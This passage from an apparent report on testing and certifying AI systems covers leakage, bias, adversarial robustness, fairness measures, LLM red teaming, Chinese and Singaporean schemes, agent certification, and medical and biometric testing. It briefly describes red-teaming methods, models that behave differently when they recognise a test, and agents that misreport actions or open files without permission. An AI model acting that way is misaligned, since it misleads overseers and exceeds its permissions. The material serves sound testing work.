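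Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Tarnwick has four images from each of 2,500 women, 500 of whom have cancer. Each image is labelled with the woman's diagnosis. An engineer shuffles the 10,000 images and puts 8,000 into the training data and 2,000 into the test data. No image is in both sets, so a search for duplicate files finds nothing. But for each test image there are three others of the same woman, and all three are also in the test data only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). For the other 99.2% of test images, the training data includes at least one image of the same woman, labelled with her diagnosis.

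Now suppose the model detects cancer in 68% of the cancer images from women who are not in its training data. For women who are, it also recognises the woman in half of the images it would otherwise miss, perhaps by an old scar, and repeats the diagnosis it learned for her.

| | Images split at random | Women split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer images in the test data | 400 | 400 |
| From women also in the training data | 397 | 0 |
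| Flagged by the model | about 336 | 272 |
| Measured sensitivity per image | 84% | 68% |
| Meets the hospitals' 75%? | Apparently | No |

The model detects cancer in new patients equally well in both columns. A bigger test would in one way be worse, because it would narrow the margin of error around the 84% without bringing that figure closer to the truth. The remedy is to put all of a woman's images in the same set. If the provider has removed the patients' identities, the tester can look for suspiciously similar images instead, although this is less reliable.

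A well-known model for detecting pneumonia had a similar problem. Schweighofer and colleagues recount that in 2017 its developers randomly assigned 80% of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to training and 20% to validation. The same patients appeared in both sets, and the model memorised features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays in a single set, the model performed worse. Because the fault was in the validation data, it could also have led the developers to choose the version that had memorised the most.

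Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the scientific literature and found leakage in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers. Schweighofer and colleagues build on their work and describe several other forms:

- *Target leakage* occurs when an input gives away the answer. On a mammogram, this could be the small metal clip that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy.
- *Temporal leakage* occurs when the training data come from a later time than the test cases. A share-price model might learn from prices that nobody could have known on the day of the prediction.
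- *Leakage in preparation* occurs when developers use the whole dataset to select inputs or adjust their scale, and only then set the test data aside.

Testers can look for target leakage by training a simple model on one input at a time. If a single input predicts the answer almost perfectly, it probably contains information that won't be available in use. The most dependable check is to test the model on new cases from a different source, since a model that relied on leakage should do noticeably worse on them. Performance can also drop for other reasons, such as unfamiliar scanners, so the tester still has to find the cause.

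### Missing groups and old data

If women over 65 make up 20% of the hospitals' patients but 5% of the training data, the measure for that group is 0.25. The count also matters, because 5% of a dataset of 400 women is only 20 people, which is too few to learn or test much. The tester can't identify an absent group from the data alone, so they need a list of groups from elsewhere, such as the hospitals' patient statistics.

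Checking data for biases that affect some groups requires sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such information to find and correct biases, if this was strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data weren't enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts this permission into a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. The conditions and safeguards remain, including the duty to delete the data afterwards. Davenport's working group left the original permission out of its standards, partly because it didn't know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

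Some questions about bias also have no technical answer. If a company has mostly hired men, its records may be accurate and still lead a CV sorter to rank men higher. Someone must decide whether to correct such data and how far. *Standardised bias?* reports a criticism that standards bodies either decide these matters themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement between groups with conflicting interests. This seems a fair warning about the bias standard. It is less of a problem for the dataset standard, since hardly anyone would dispute that duplicate patients and wrong diagnoses are defects.

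The measure of age depends on a limit that someone has to justify. For Tarnwick, a natural limit might be the date the hospitals last replaced their scanners. Newer images aren't always better, because their labels can be less certain. If the laboratory calls a woman healthy only after two years without a diagnosis, its healthy cases are always at least two years old. A reasonable compromise is to use the older cases for the main test and check separately whether recent images look different.

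### What auditors find

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen many of these faults in companies seeking a certificate. Schweighofer and colleagues list them as typical mistakes but do not say how often they occur.

Several cases involve leakage. Some developers had split images from the same video between the training and test data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so this resembles the example with several images per woman. Others had prepared the whole dataset before dividing it, or hadn't dealt with large numbers of duplicates. Some had collected data for different parts of the application domain from different internet sources, which risks the same problem as with the bird calls.

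The auditors also found mistakes in how the domain was defined. Besides the problems with regional data and simulated conditions mentioned earlier, some definitions left out technical details of how the data were recorded. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a customer's camera is similar enough to the one used in the test.

The auditors also found datasets that underrepresented groups within the intended domain, and companies that had neglected biases. Some companies already had an analysis of unusual cases that pointed to systematic weaknesses in the model and its data, but the developers ignored it because the validation score looked good enough.

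### Why a data finding is expensive

Point 4.6 of Annex VII, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires retraining before a new application when the training data are at fault. Such a fault is therefore expensive to correct, whereas a provider can often repair a weak test report by running a better test on the same model.

For Tarnwick, this could mean finding images from older scanners, getting permission to use them and confirming the diagnoses. If the hospitals have no suitable archive, the healthy cases alone would take two years. Tarnwick would then retrain the model, choose a new alarm threshold and repeat its tests. If its developers had studied the old test cases to find out what went wrong, it would also need new test cases.

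The rule can seem harsh to a provider that has to retrain a system with 81% sensitivity because part of its training data has a fault. The best reason for retraining is that the 81% may depend on the same fault, as in the case of the overlooked tumours. This reason is weaker if an independent laboratory measured the 81% on its own cases, with its own diagnoses. The notified body then has good evidence of performance, but a good score doesn't satisfy Article 10, which is a separate requirement. It would be sensible to reserve refusal for faults that could affect people, and the words "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" allow assessors to do this.

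The rule covers the data "used to train" the system, so a fault found only in the test data should require new tests but no retraining. This gives providers a reason to argue that a fault lies in the test data. The rule doesn't specify whether the provider must retrain the model from scratch or may continue training the existing one on better data. Continuing is much cheaper, but the model might keep some of what it learned from the faulty data. The rule never applies where providers assess themselves, because no notified body can issue a refusal.

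### When nobody can check the data

These checks suit a collection of mammograms but work less well for the text used to train a large language model, which no team of people could read in full. A tester can read a random sample, as Chinese rules for generative AI require. The sample gives a good estimate of common faults but usually misses rare ones. If one document in a million contains dangerous instructions, a set of a billion documents has about a thousand such documents, but a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any.

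Software can read far more records than people can. Jung and colleagues estimated that their language-model check would take about two weeks for 41 million taxi records. At that speed, a billion records would take about a year, though more computers would shorten this. The model also makes mistakes, so someone would have to measure its accuracy on a sample that people have read.

A provider may not have all the data used to train its system. A company that builds a CV sorter on a bought-in language model can show an assessor the CVs it used for further training, but usually not the text the developer used to train the original model. Article 10 doesn't expressly state how far its requirements apply to that earlier training. The company also can't rule out that the model was trained on published test questions. It can avoid this leakage by writing new questions or using CVs written after the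 model was trained, but this reveals little about what else the model learned.

Flawless data don't guarantee a good product. The European bias draft also covers bias that comes from the design of the algorithm. Tarnwick could train on perfectly labelled images from every scanner and still miss cancers because it set the alarm threshold too high. A chatbot trained on accurate data can still behave harmfully. For example, a model trained on an accurate toxicology textbook may tell a poisoner which dose is fatal.

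## How are robustness, fairness and open-ended output measured?

Testers have to decide what to measure, even when their data is flawless. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), technical specification TS 42119-2, applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI and bases this choice mainly on risk. Testers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each problem is, rank the problems and then choose how to deal with each one.

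One risk for Tarnwick is that its software misses tumours on images from older scanners. This is serious and fairly likely, so the testers would check whether the data include enough of these images and then measure the model's sensitivity on them. Another risk is that a hospital's archive sends images at the wrong resolution. A test of the model alone wouldn't reveal that, so the testers would have to run the model and the archive together. The specification keeps the usual stages of software testing, from single units of code to acceptance by the customer, and adds data quality testing and model testing for AI. Some risks, such as a lack of training among a company's developers, need a remedy other than testing.

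This approach focuses testing on the risks that matter, but the tests can only be as good as the list of risks. Tarnwick won't test for older scanners if nobody there thinks of them.

Other parts of the series cover verification and validation (Part 3), red teaming (Part 7) and systems that answer text prompts with generated text (Part 8). According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore proposed Part 8 to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

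### Robustness: variation, attack and proof

A robust system keeps working acceptably when its inputs differ from the ones it was built for. The difference may be accidental, such as a blurred image, or deliberate, such as an image that someone has altered to fool the system.

To measure robustness to accidental variation, the tester collects or simulates each kind of change and measures performance on each separately. The researchers who improved the emotion-recognition program for the art installation simulated darkness, noise, blur, head coverings and strands of hair, among other changes. Accuracy stayed above 66% for all of them except blur, where it fell to 54.9%. That is below the 60% overall accuracy they required, but they accepted it because the installation's operators can keep the camera in focus. Simulated blur may also differ from the blur of a badly focused lens.

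Some inputs are so unusual that the system shouldn't try to handle them. Tarnwick's software might receive a mammogram from an unsupported scanner, or an X-ray of a knee. Schweighofer and colleagues describe how TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors check a system's defences against such inputs. The provider must define the unusual situations and collect test data for each. It uses validation data to set the alarm threshold and test data to measure how well the system detects the unusual inputs, and it specifies what happens after an alarm. The tester should also count how many ordinary images the system rejects, because a system that rejected every image would score perfectly on detecting unusual ones.

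A deliberate attack is a search for the most damaging change within some limit. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where *L* is again the penalty for a wrong answer and ε is the largest change allowed. For images, a common choice lets each pixel's brightness move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, about 3%, which people hardly notice. In a well-known example, a change of this kind makes a classifier label a photograph of a pig as an airliner.

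Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the system gets right under every permitted change:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds for case *i* and as 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every permitted change, so a test can only produce an upper limit on the true figure. Suppose Tarnwick's software flags 324 of 400 cancers on the original images, or 81%. An attack program then finds changes that make it miss 84 of the 324. The software would therefore flag at most 240 cancers, or 60%, under any permitted change, and a better attack program might lower that figure further, as often happens. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, defences still struggle against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. A provider that reports only results against an old, standard attack has therefore shown little about its system's robustness.

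A lower limit on the robust figure requires a mathematical proof. A simple model might compute the score 3a − 2b + c from three inputs and raise an alarm if the score is above zero. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. An image with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps its alarm under every permitted change, but one with a score of 0.5 can lose it. For a neural network, proof software calculates similar limits layer by layer. These limits are usually wider than the true ones, so a proof can fail even when no harmful change exists. If the software could prove 180 of Tarnwick's 400 cases safe, the true robust figure would lie between 45% and 60%.

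The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which produce proofs.

A proof can cover more changes than any number of tests, but it applies only to the images and the limit it was calculated for. Estimating how many future patients' images would be equally safe still requires a random sample. A limit of 3% per pixel probably doesn't cover the difference between two scanners, so a proof wouldn't help with Tarnwick's main problem. Attacks matter more for fraud detection or face recognition, where someone could gain from fooling the system.

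### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose CV-sorting software handles 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 are suitable for the job, and in group B, 30 are. The software invites 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants invited | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
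| All applicants invited | 56 of 100 (56%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Invited applicants who are suitable | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

Whether this is fair depends on the measure.

- *Equalised odds* requires the software to invite the same share of suitable applicants from each group, and the same share of unsuitable ones. The software meets it.
- *Statistical parity* requires the same share of all applicants from each group. The software fails, with 56% against 38%.
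- *Predictive parity* requires an invitation to be equally reliable for each group. The software fails here too, with 86% against 63%.

Better engineering won't remove the conflict between the first two. If the software invites a share *t* of suitable applicants and a share *u* of unsuitable ones in both groups, statistical parity requires

0.6t + 0.4u = 0.3t + 0.7u

which is true only if *t* equals *u*. The software would then be as likely to invite an unsuitable applicant as a suitable one, and the employer might as well draw lots. Tarnwick-style testing can measure each kind of gap precisely, but somebody still has to decide which gap matters.

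A tester can check statistical parity by counting invitations, but the other two measures require knowing who was suitable. If that information comes from past managers who underrated group B, software can satisfy equalised odds by copying their mistakes.

European discrimination law doesn't specify which of these measures to use. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, and that it doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group. It can be lawful if the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. The same gap of 18 percentage points in invitations might therefore be lawful if it came from requiring a licence that the job needs, and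 unlawful if it came from a preference for unbroken careers that the employer couldn't justify.

Meding points out that the AI Act leaves "bias" undefined and that its main rule on bias concerns the data. The Act addresses biased outputs directly only for systems that keep learning after sale. Discrimination law still applies to what the software does, so a CV sorter could pass the data checks and still expose an employer to a discrimination claim.

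A provider can calculate several fairness measures and publish only the most flattering result, which is known as fairness hacking. To prevent this, TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have the provider choose the measure and its limit before the test, considering how a wrong prediction would harm the person affected. The tester should arguably report the other measures too, so that an employer with different priorities can see them. As with the data, the tester should also check groups that combine characteristics, such as older women.

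### The emotion program and the Fraunhofer catalogue

The emotion-recognition study applied several of these measures in one assessment. The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works like a detailed questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor gathers documents and measurements and uses them to argue that the system meets it. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, so a pass covers only those two dimensions. They did not have time to assess other dimensions with the same medium risk.

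*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* could not measure fairness at first because its images came without information about the people in them. It then used software called FairFace to estimate each person's gender, ethnicity and age, added a third collection of faces, and replaced a network of about 1,700 parameters with one of over 300,000. The new program was right for 69.8% of female faces and 66.2% of male ones, and for nearly 70% of Caucasian, 67% of Asian and 62% of African-American faces. The paper calls these gaps acceptable but gives no numerical limit. The gaps also depend on FairFace's estimates. Equal accuracy can also hide unequal mistakes, for instance if the program mistook calm for anger more often in one group than in another.

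The researchers measured reliability by how confident the program was in its answers. Its average confidence rose from about 27% to 78.7%. Entropy, which measures how evenly a program spreads its confidence over the possible answers, fell from 1.38 to 0.53, on a scale where the maximum for four emotions is about 1.39. The researchers count both changes as improvements, and they mostly are, but a program that is 78.7% confident on average and right 68.2% of the time is probably overconfident. A more useful test would check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

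The researchers don't consider their self-certification a legal conformity assessment. The harmonised standards they would have needed for a presumption of conformity were not available. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the AI Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. Filling it in doesn't replace the Act's own procedure, but the researchers found it useful as a guide during development.

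### When there is no single right answer

The emotion program chooses one of four answers, and a tester can look up the right one. An airport chatbot that explains how to change terminals can phrase a good answer in thousands of ways, and whether an answer is polite doesn't depend on whether it is correct. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers products like this chatbot, which are built on large language models.

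Testing usually starts with a question bank, a fixed set of prompts with reference answers or grading rules. The prompts should resemble what users will type, including spelling mistakes and confused requests. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but if 50 random prompts produce no failures, testers can only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%. That limit might be acceptable for an airport chatbot but would be far too high for one that gives medical advice.

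Testers then have to grade the answers. A simple program can check whether a flight number is correct, but it will miss an insult with unusual spelling. People understand context better, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Many testers therefore use another language model as a judge. IMDA warns that such judges can grade the same answer differently on different runs and may favour longer answers. It recommends that human experts check a sample of their grades.

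Even a fairly good judge can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unsafe, and the judge catches 80% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones. It then flags 40 unsafe answers and 38 safe ones, so the tester reports a failure rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. If a second chatbot gave only 10 unsafe answers, the same judge would flag about 48 answers, or 4.8%. The first chatbot's reported failure rate would be less than twice the second's, although it gave five times as many unsafe answers.

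A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first chatbot this gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 5%. To estimate the two error rates, people have to grade a random sample of the same answers, including ones that the judge passed. The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates, and they may differ between languages and topics.

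Chatbots also vary from one run to the next. If a chatbot answers a question harmfully 10% of the time, five runs have a 59% chance of all looking fine. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the average or the worst run counts. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time on every question would score 95% on average, but would get only 77% of the questions right five times in a row. The average may be the more sensible figure for a company's internal search tool, but a patient asking about drug doses would care about the worst run.

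Testing only the final answer can miss faults. A chatbot might look up the wrong document but still answer correctly from general knowledge, then fail when a question depends on the right document. IMDA therefore recommends also testing components such as the search function and the filters that block harmful text.

### Red teaming

A question bank covers the failures its writers anticipated. Red teaming is a planned attempt to provoke failures, in which testers react to what the system does. They may lead it towards a harmful answer over several turns, pretend to be someone else or disguise a request. They can also play ordinary users who ask confusing questions.

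Either people or software can write the test prompts. IMDA describes a case in which the testing company Prism Eval tested AskMax, the customer service chatbot of Changi Airport in Singapore. Prism Eval's program wrote prompts in six categories, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. A language model scored each reply, and the program used the scores to refine its next attempt.

As with altered images, a successful attack proves a weakness exists, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Testers may report how often attacks succeed or how many turns they take, but these figures depend on the attackers as much as on the system, so two chatbots' figures are comparable only if the same attackers spent the same effort on both.

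Models also fail when no one is attacking them. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries test language models for cultural bias in their own languages. They found that biased answers were not uncommon in everyday conversations. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, often in situations involving caregiving.

### China's numerical limits

Chinese authorities have set numerical criteria for much of this. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) as document TC260-003, which became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. That standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the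 authorities.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
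| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The main text sets the 90% limit and prohibits using any data source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

The two refusal tests work well together because a model can't pass both by refusing every question or by answering every question. The questions it should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking sensitive topics.

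An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination and privacy violations, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. A high score therefore means a service follows Chinese content rules, which only partly overlap with what a European buyer would call safety.

The standard also makes no allowance for chance. A service whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass the manual check of 1,000 answers about half the time, and one at 89% would pass about one time in six. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is above 90%, a service would need about 916 acceptable answers. A service can also pass on average while failing completely on one risk. The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions but only 20 for some risks, including privacy. A random draw of 1,000 from a bank that just meets these minimums would contain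 about ten questions on privacy, and a service could get all ten wrong and still pass. A separate minimum pass rate for each risk would prevent this.

Even so, the standard has an advantage over the European rules because outsiders can repeat its tests and check the result against a number. But CSET, the American research centre that translated the text, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

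### Singapore's pilot

Singapore started from real products instead of limits. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each product had to be in use or about to be. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and checks of the company's procedures didn't count as testing.

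AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for external ones, in ten industries that included banking and healthcare. Most participants wanted to test for accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made question banks, except to test for harmful content in products for the public. Nobody had suitable test data available, so people and AI had to create it. People and language models were the most common graders.

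The pilot was meant to find out how to test, and it didn't certify anything. Its lesson about test data still matters for certification, because two products' scores are hard to compare if each product needs its own questions. A certifier could address this by standardising how testers write and grade questions while letting the questions vary.

A buyer also needs to know which testing firms are competent. The AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation programme for them in May 2026 and planned to open it by the third quarter of the year. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is valid for 12 months, covers only a defined scope, and doesn't guarantee the safety of the systems a firm tests.

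### Agents

As well as writing text, an agent might issue refunds, change bookings or edit files by operating other software, known as calling tools. A tester can't grade it on its final message alone, because an agent may report that it has issued a refund after sending the money to the wrong customer. The tester has to inspect the accounts afterwards, and also the steps the agent took, since it can reach the right result by reading files it had no permission to open. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

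Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to real use. Agent tests also need to be properly isolated from outside systems, because an agent's mistakes can do real damage.

Companies can already have AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a private standard from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Certification combines an audit of a company's safeguards with technical tests. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by the AI agent vendor Fin, lists hallucinations (made-up information), unsafe tool calls and attacks among the risks tested. According to the auditing firm Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with tests every quarter. Stateofai.pages.dev reports that the automation company UiPath received a certificate for three products on 9 March 2026, after an audit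 that covered more than 2,000 scenarios. The certificate lasts 12 months if the company repeats the technical tests every three months.

Quarterly tests suit products that change this often, and an outside auditor is better than self-assessment. But the start-up that wrote the standard also carries out technical evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme's success. The test scenarios come from past incidents, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the agents fail in their work. If the scenarios were a random sample of that work, 2,000 without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. The number of scenarios also doesn't show how many the products failed at first. Certified companies receive a report with the evaluation results, and a buyer should ask to see it and check whether the retests used new scenarios.

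## Why does the test depend on the product and the sector?

Suppose three companies buy the same image classifier and train it on their own pictures. One uses it to pick out damaged parcels on a conveyor belt, another to find cancer in mammograms, and the third to detect pedestrians from a moving car. Each company tests its version and finds that 99% of its answers are correct.

A 1% error rate may be acceptable for the parcel company. If it handles 100,000 parcels a day, the classifier makes 1,000 mistakes. Checking an intact parcel that the classifier pulled out costs about €2 in labour, and a damaged parcel that gets through costs about €18 in complaints and refunds. The mistakes therefore cost between €2,000 and €18,000 a day, depending on how many are of each kind, and the company can compare this with the cost of checking by hand.

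The same accuracy figure may be worthless for mammograms. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

The car's camera might take 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, so 99% accuracy still means more than 1,000 mistakes an hour. Most could be harmless, because the car compares successive images and one bad image lasts a thirtieth of a second. But if 30 mistakes in a row fall in the second when a child steps into the road, the car may hit the child, even though its accuracy could still be 99%.

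| | Damaged parcels | Mammograms | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester tests | The camera, classifier and conveyor | The software at a fixed threshold, often with the doctor who uses it | The whole vehicle, on a given kind of road |
| One case | One parcel | One woman | One encounter with a pedestrian |
| Reference answer | A worker's inspection | A biopsy, or two years without a diagnosis | The person's measured position at each moment |
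| Cost of a miss | A refund | Later treatment, possibly death | Injury or death |
| Cost of a false alarm | A minute of a worker's time | Another examination and some anxious days | Sudden braking, perhaps a crash from behind |
| Tolerable error rate | Whatever is cheaper than sorting by hand | A medical judgement | Too low to measure by counting deaths in a test |

The costs also affect how the company should set the classifier. Suppose it gives a probability *p* that the parcel is damaged, the woman has cancer or a person is in the road. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, an alarm is worth raising when

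p > F / (F + M)

For the parcels, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is about 2%, and if missing a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as needless braking, it is about 0.01%. The same model with the same outputs would therefore need three different thresholds. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which the tester has to check, and that someone is willing to say how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall.

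### Medicine: testing the clinic along with the software

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The program IDx-DR decides from photographs of the retina whether a patient should see an eye doctor. No specialist reads the images first, so a software error can directly lead to a mistake in care. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main trial of IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

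The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial. Staff at the sites took the photographs after a short training course, as they would in normal use. Specialist photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which a reading centre graded to produce the reference answer. The reference answer therefore drew on more information than the software received, which is a good safeguard against the problem of the overlooked tumours, where the software and the labels miss the same things.

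The researchers had set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and could give a result for 96.1% of patients. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software, its first authorisation of an AI system that makes a diagnosis on its own.

These results are good, but they do not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%. Under the rule for Tarnwick's hospitals, the whole interval has to lie above the requirement, so a laboratory applying that rule could not have passed the software against a requirement of 85%.

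Testers must also decide how to count unreadable images, a question that hardly arises for parcel sorters. If such images were equally common among people with the disease and each counted as a miss, the sensitivity would fall to about 84%. That would be too harsh, since a clinic would normally send these patients to an eye doctor. But leaving them out would overstate the software's performance, so it was sensible to report the share of readable patients as a separate result. A test on photographs taken by specialists would not have revealed this problem.

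When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a legal category, retinal diagnostic software, and set conditions for later products in it. These conditions are unusually close to the statistical rules discussed earlier. Makers must report confidence intervals for every performance measure, and they may not treat several images of one patient as independent without a good reason. They must also measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. A later maker can argue that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it must still meet these conditions.

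The FDA has a different category for software that helps radiologists find and diagnose cancer, and the maker has to show that doctors perform better with the software than without it. Suppose Tarnwick's software finds 81% of cancers alone and the radiologists find 75% alone. If their misses were independent and the radiologists acted on every correct alarm, together they would find about 95%. If both miss the same subtle tumours, together they might find hardly more than 81%. If the radiologists ignore the alarms, they will still find 75%. All three outcomes are possible with the same software sensitivity, so somebody has to test the doctors and the software together.

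The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers all kinds of medical AI. It recommends testing on data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results for relevant subgroups. It also covers how to describe the model and its limits to users. The product categories add requirements specific to, for example, retinas or breasts.

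In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so a notified body takes part in the assessment. The manufacturer has to carry out a clinical evaluation to show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work together, divides the evidence for software into three parts. For Tarnwick, the first would show that the marks its software looks for are associated with cancer. The second would show that the software reliably finds those marks in an image. The third would show that doctors get useful results when they use the software with the intended patients.

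Neither system always requires a new trial like the one for IDx-DR. Many makers test on stored images, which is much cheaper and often sufficient if the software's users won't take the images themselves. Neither system sets a general minimum sensitivity either. But EU device law requires manufacturers to judge risks and benefits against the state of the art, which gives an assessor a basis for comparison that the AI Act lacks. If Tarnwick set its own threshold at 65%, the assessor could compare it with the results of radiologists and competing programs. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirements for data, robustness and logs will apply in addition to the clinical evaluation.

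### Biometrics: two error rates and a fake face

A face recognition system compares two images, such as a live face and a passport photograph, and gives a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Laboratories measure two rates:

false match rate = false matches / comparisons between different people

false non-match rate = missed matches / comparisons between images of the same person

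A higher threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so neither is informative without the other.

The acceptable false match rate depends on how many comparisons the product makes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a thief who picks up a phone has a very small chance of unlocking it. If the police use the same algorithm and threshold to search a list of a million people, each search for someone who isn't on the list will produce about 100 false matches, and officers would go after innocent people.

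The ISO/IEC 19795 series sets out how to test biometric performance. In a technology evaluation, the laboratory runs algorithms on stored images. It can make millions of comparisons and give every algorithm the same images, but it can't find out whether people stand in the wrong place at an airport gate. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use the complete device in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures the system in real use, but testers often don't know people's true identities.

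In all these tests, people present their own faces or fingers. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of presentation attacks, in which someone uses a fake such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet or a silicone fingerprint. The laboratory makes several kinds of fake and reports the success rate for each, because an average would hide the danger. If nine kinds never work and the tenth always does, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows this will use the tenth.

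The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, uses both kinds of test to certify biometric components. Its first requirements, from 2018, capped the false acceptance rate at 1 in 10,000, the false rejection rate at 3% and the success rate of each kind of fake at 20%. The alliance has since revised the requirements, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

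Laboratories had to test with at least 245 people, who can form 29,890 pairs. If none of these pairs produces a false match, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the false match rate of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. However, the pairs aren't independent, since each person appears in 244 of them. One volunteer with a face that the system easily confuses with others could spoil the result, and a sample without such a person could make the product look better than it is. Pairing people is still a clever way to get a strict test from a small group, but Tarnwick has no equivalent method for women with cancer.

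In NIST's continuing technology evaluation of face recognition, the leading algorithms now miss well under 1% of true matches between good photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million. But *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms and found that false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups of people. The rates were generally highest for West and East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China did not have the high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the developers' training data played a part. A threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for one group could therefore give 1 in 100 for another, so a border authority needs to know the rates for the people who cross its border.

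The AI Act makes a similar distinction between uses. It lists remote identification as high-risk, but not systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A maker could therefore sell the same algorithm as an ordinary product for phones and as a high-risk product for searching crowds.

### Driving: when no sample is large enough

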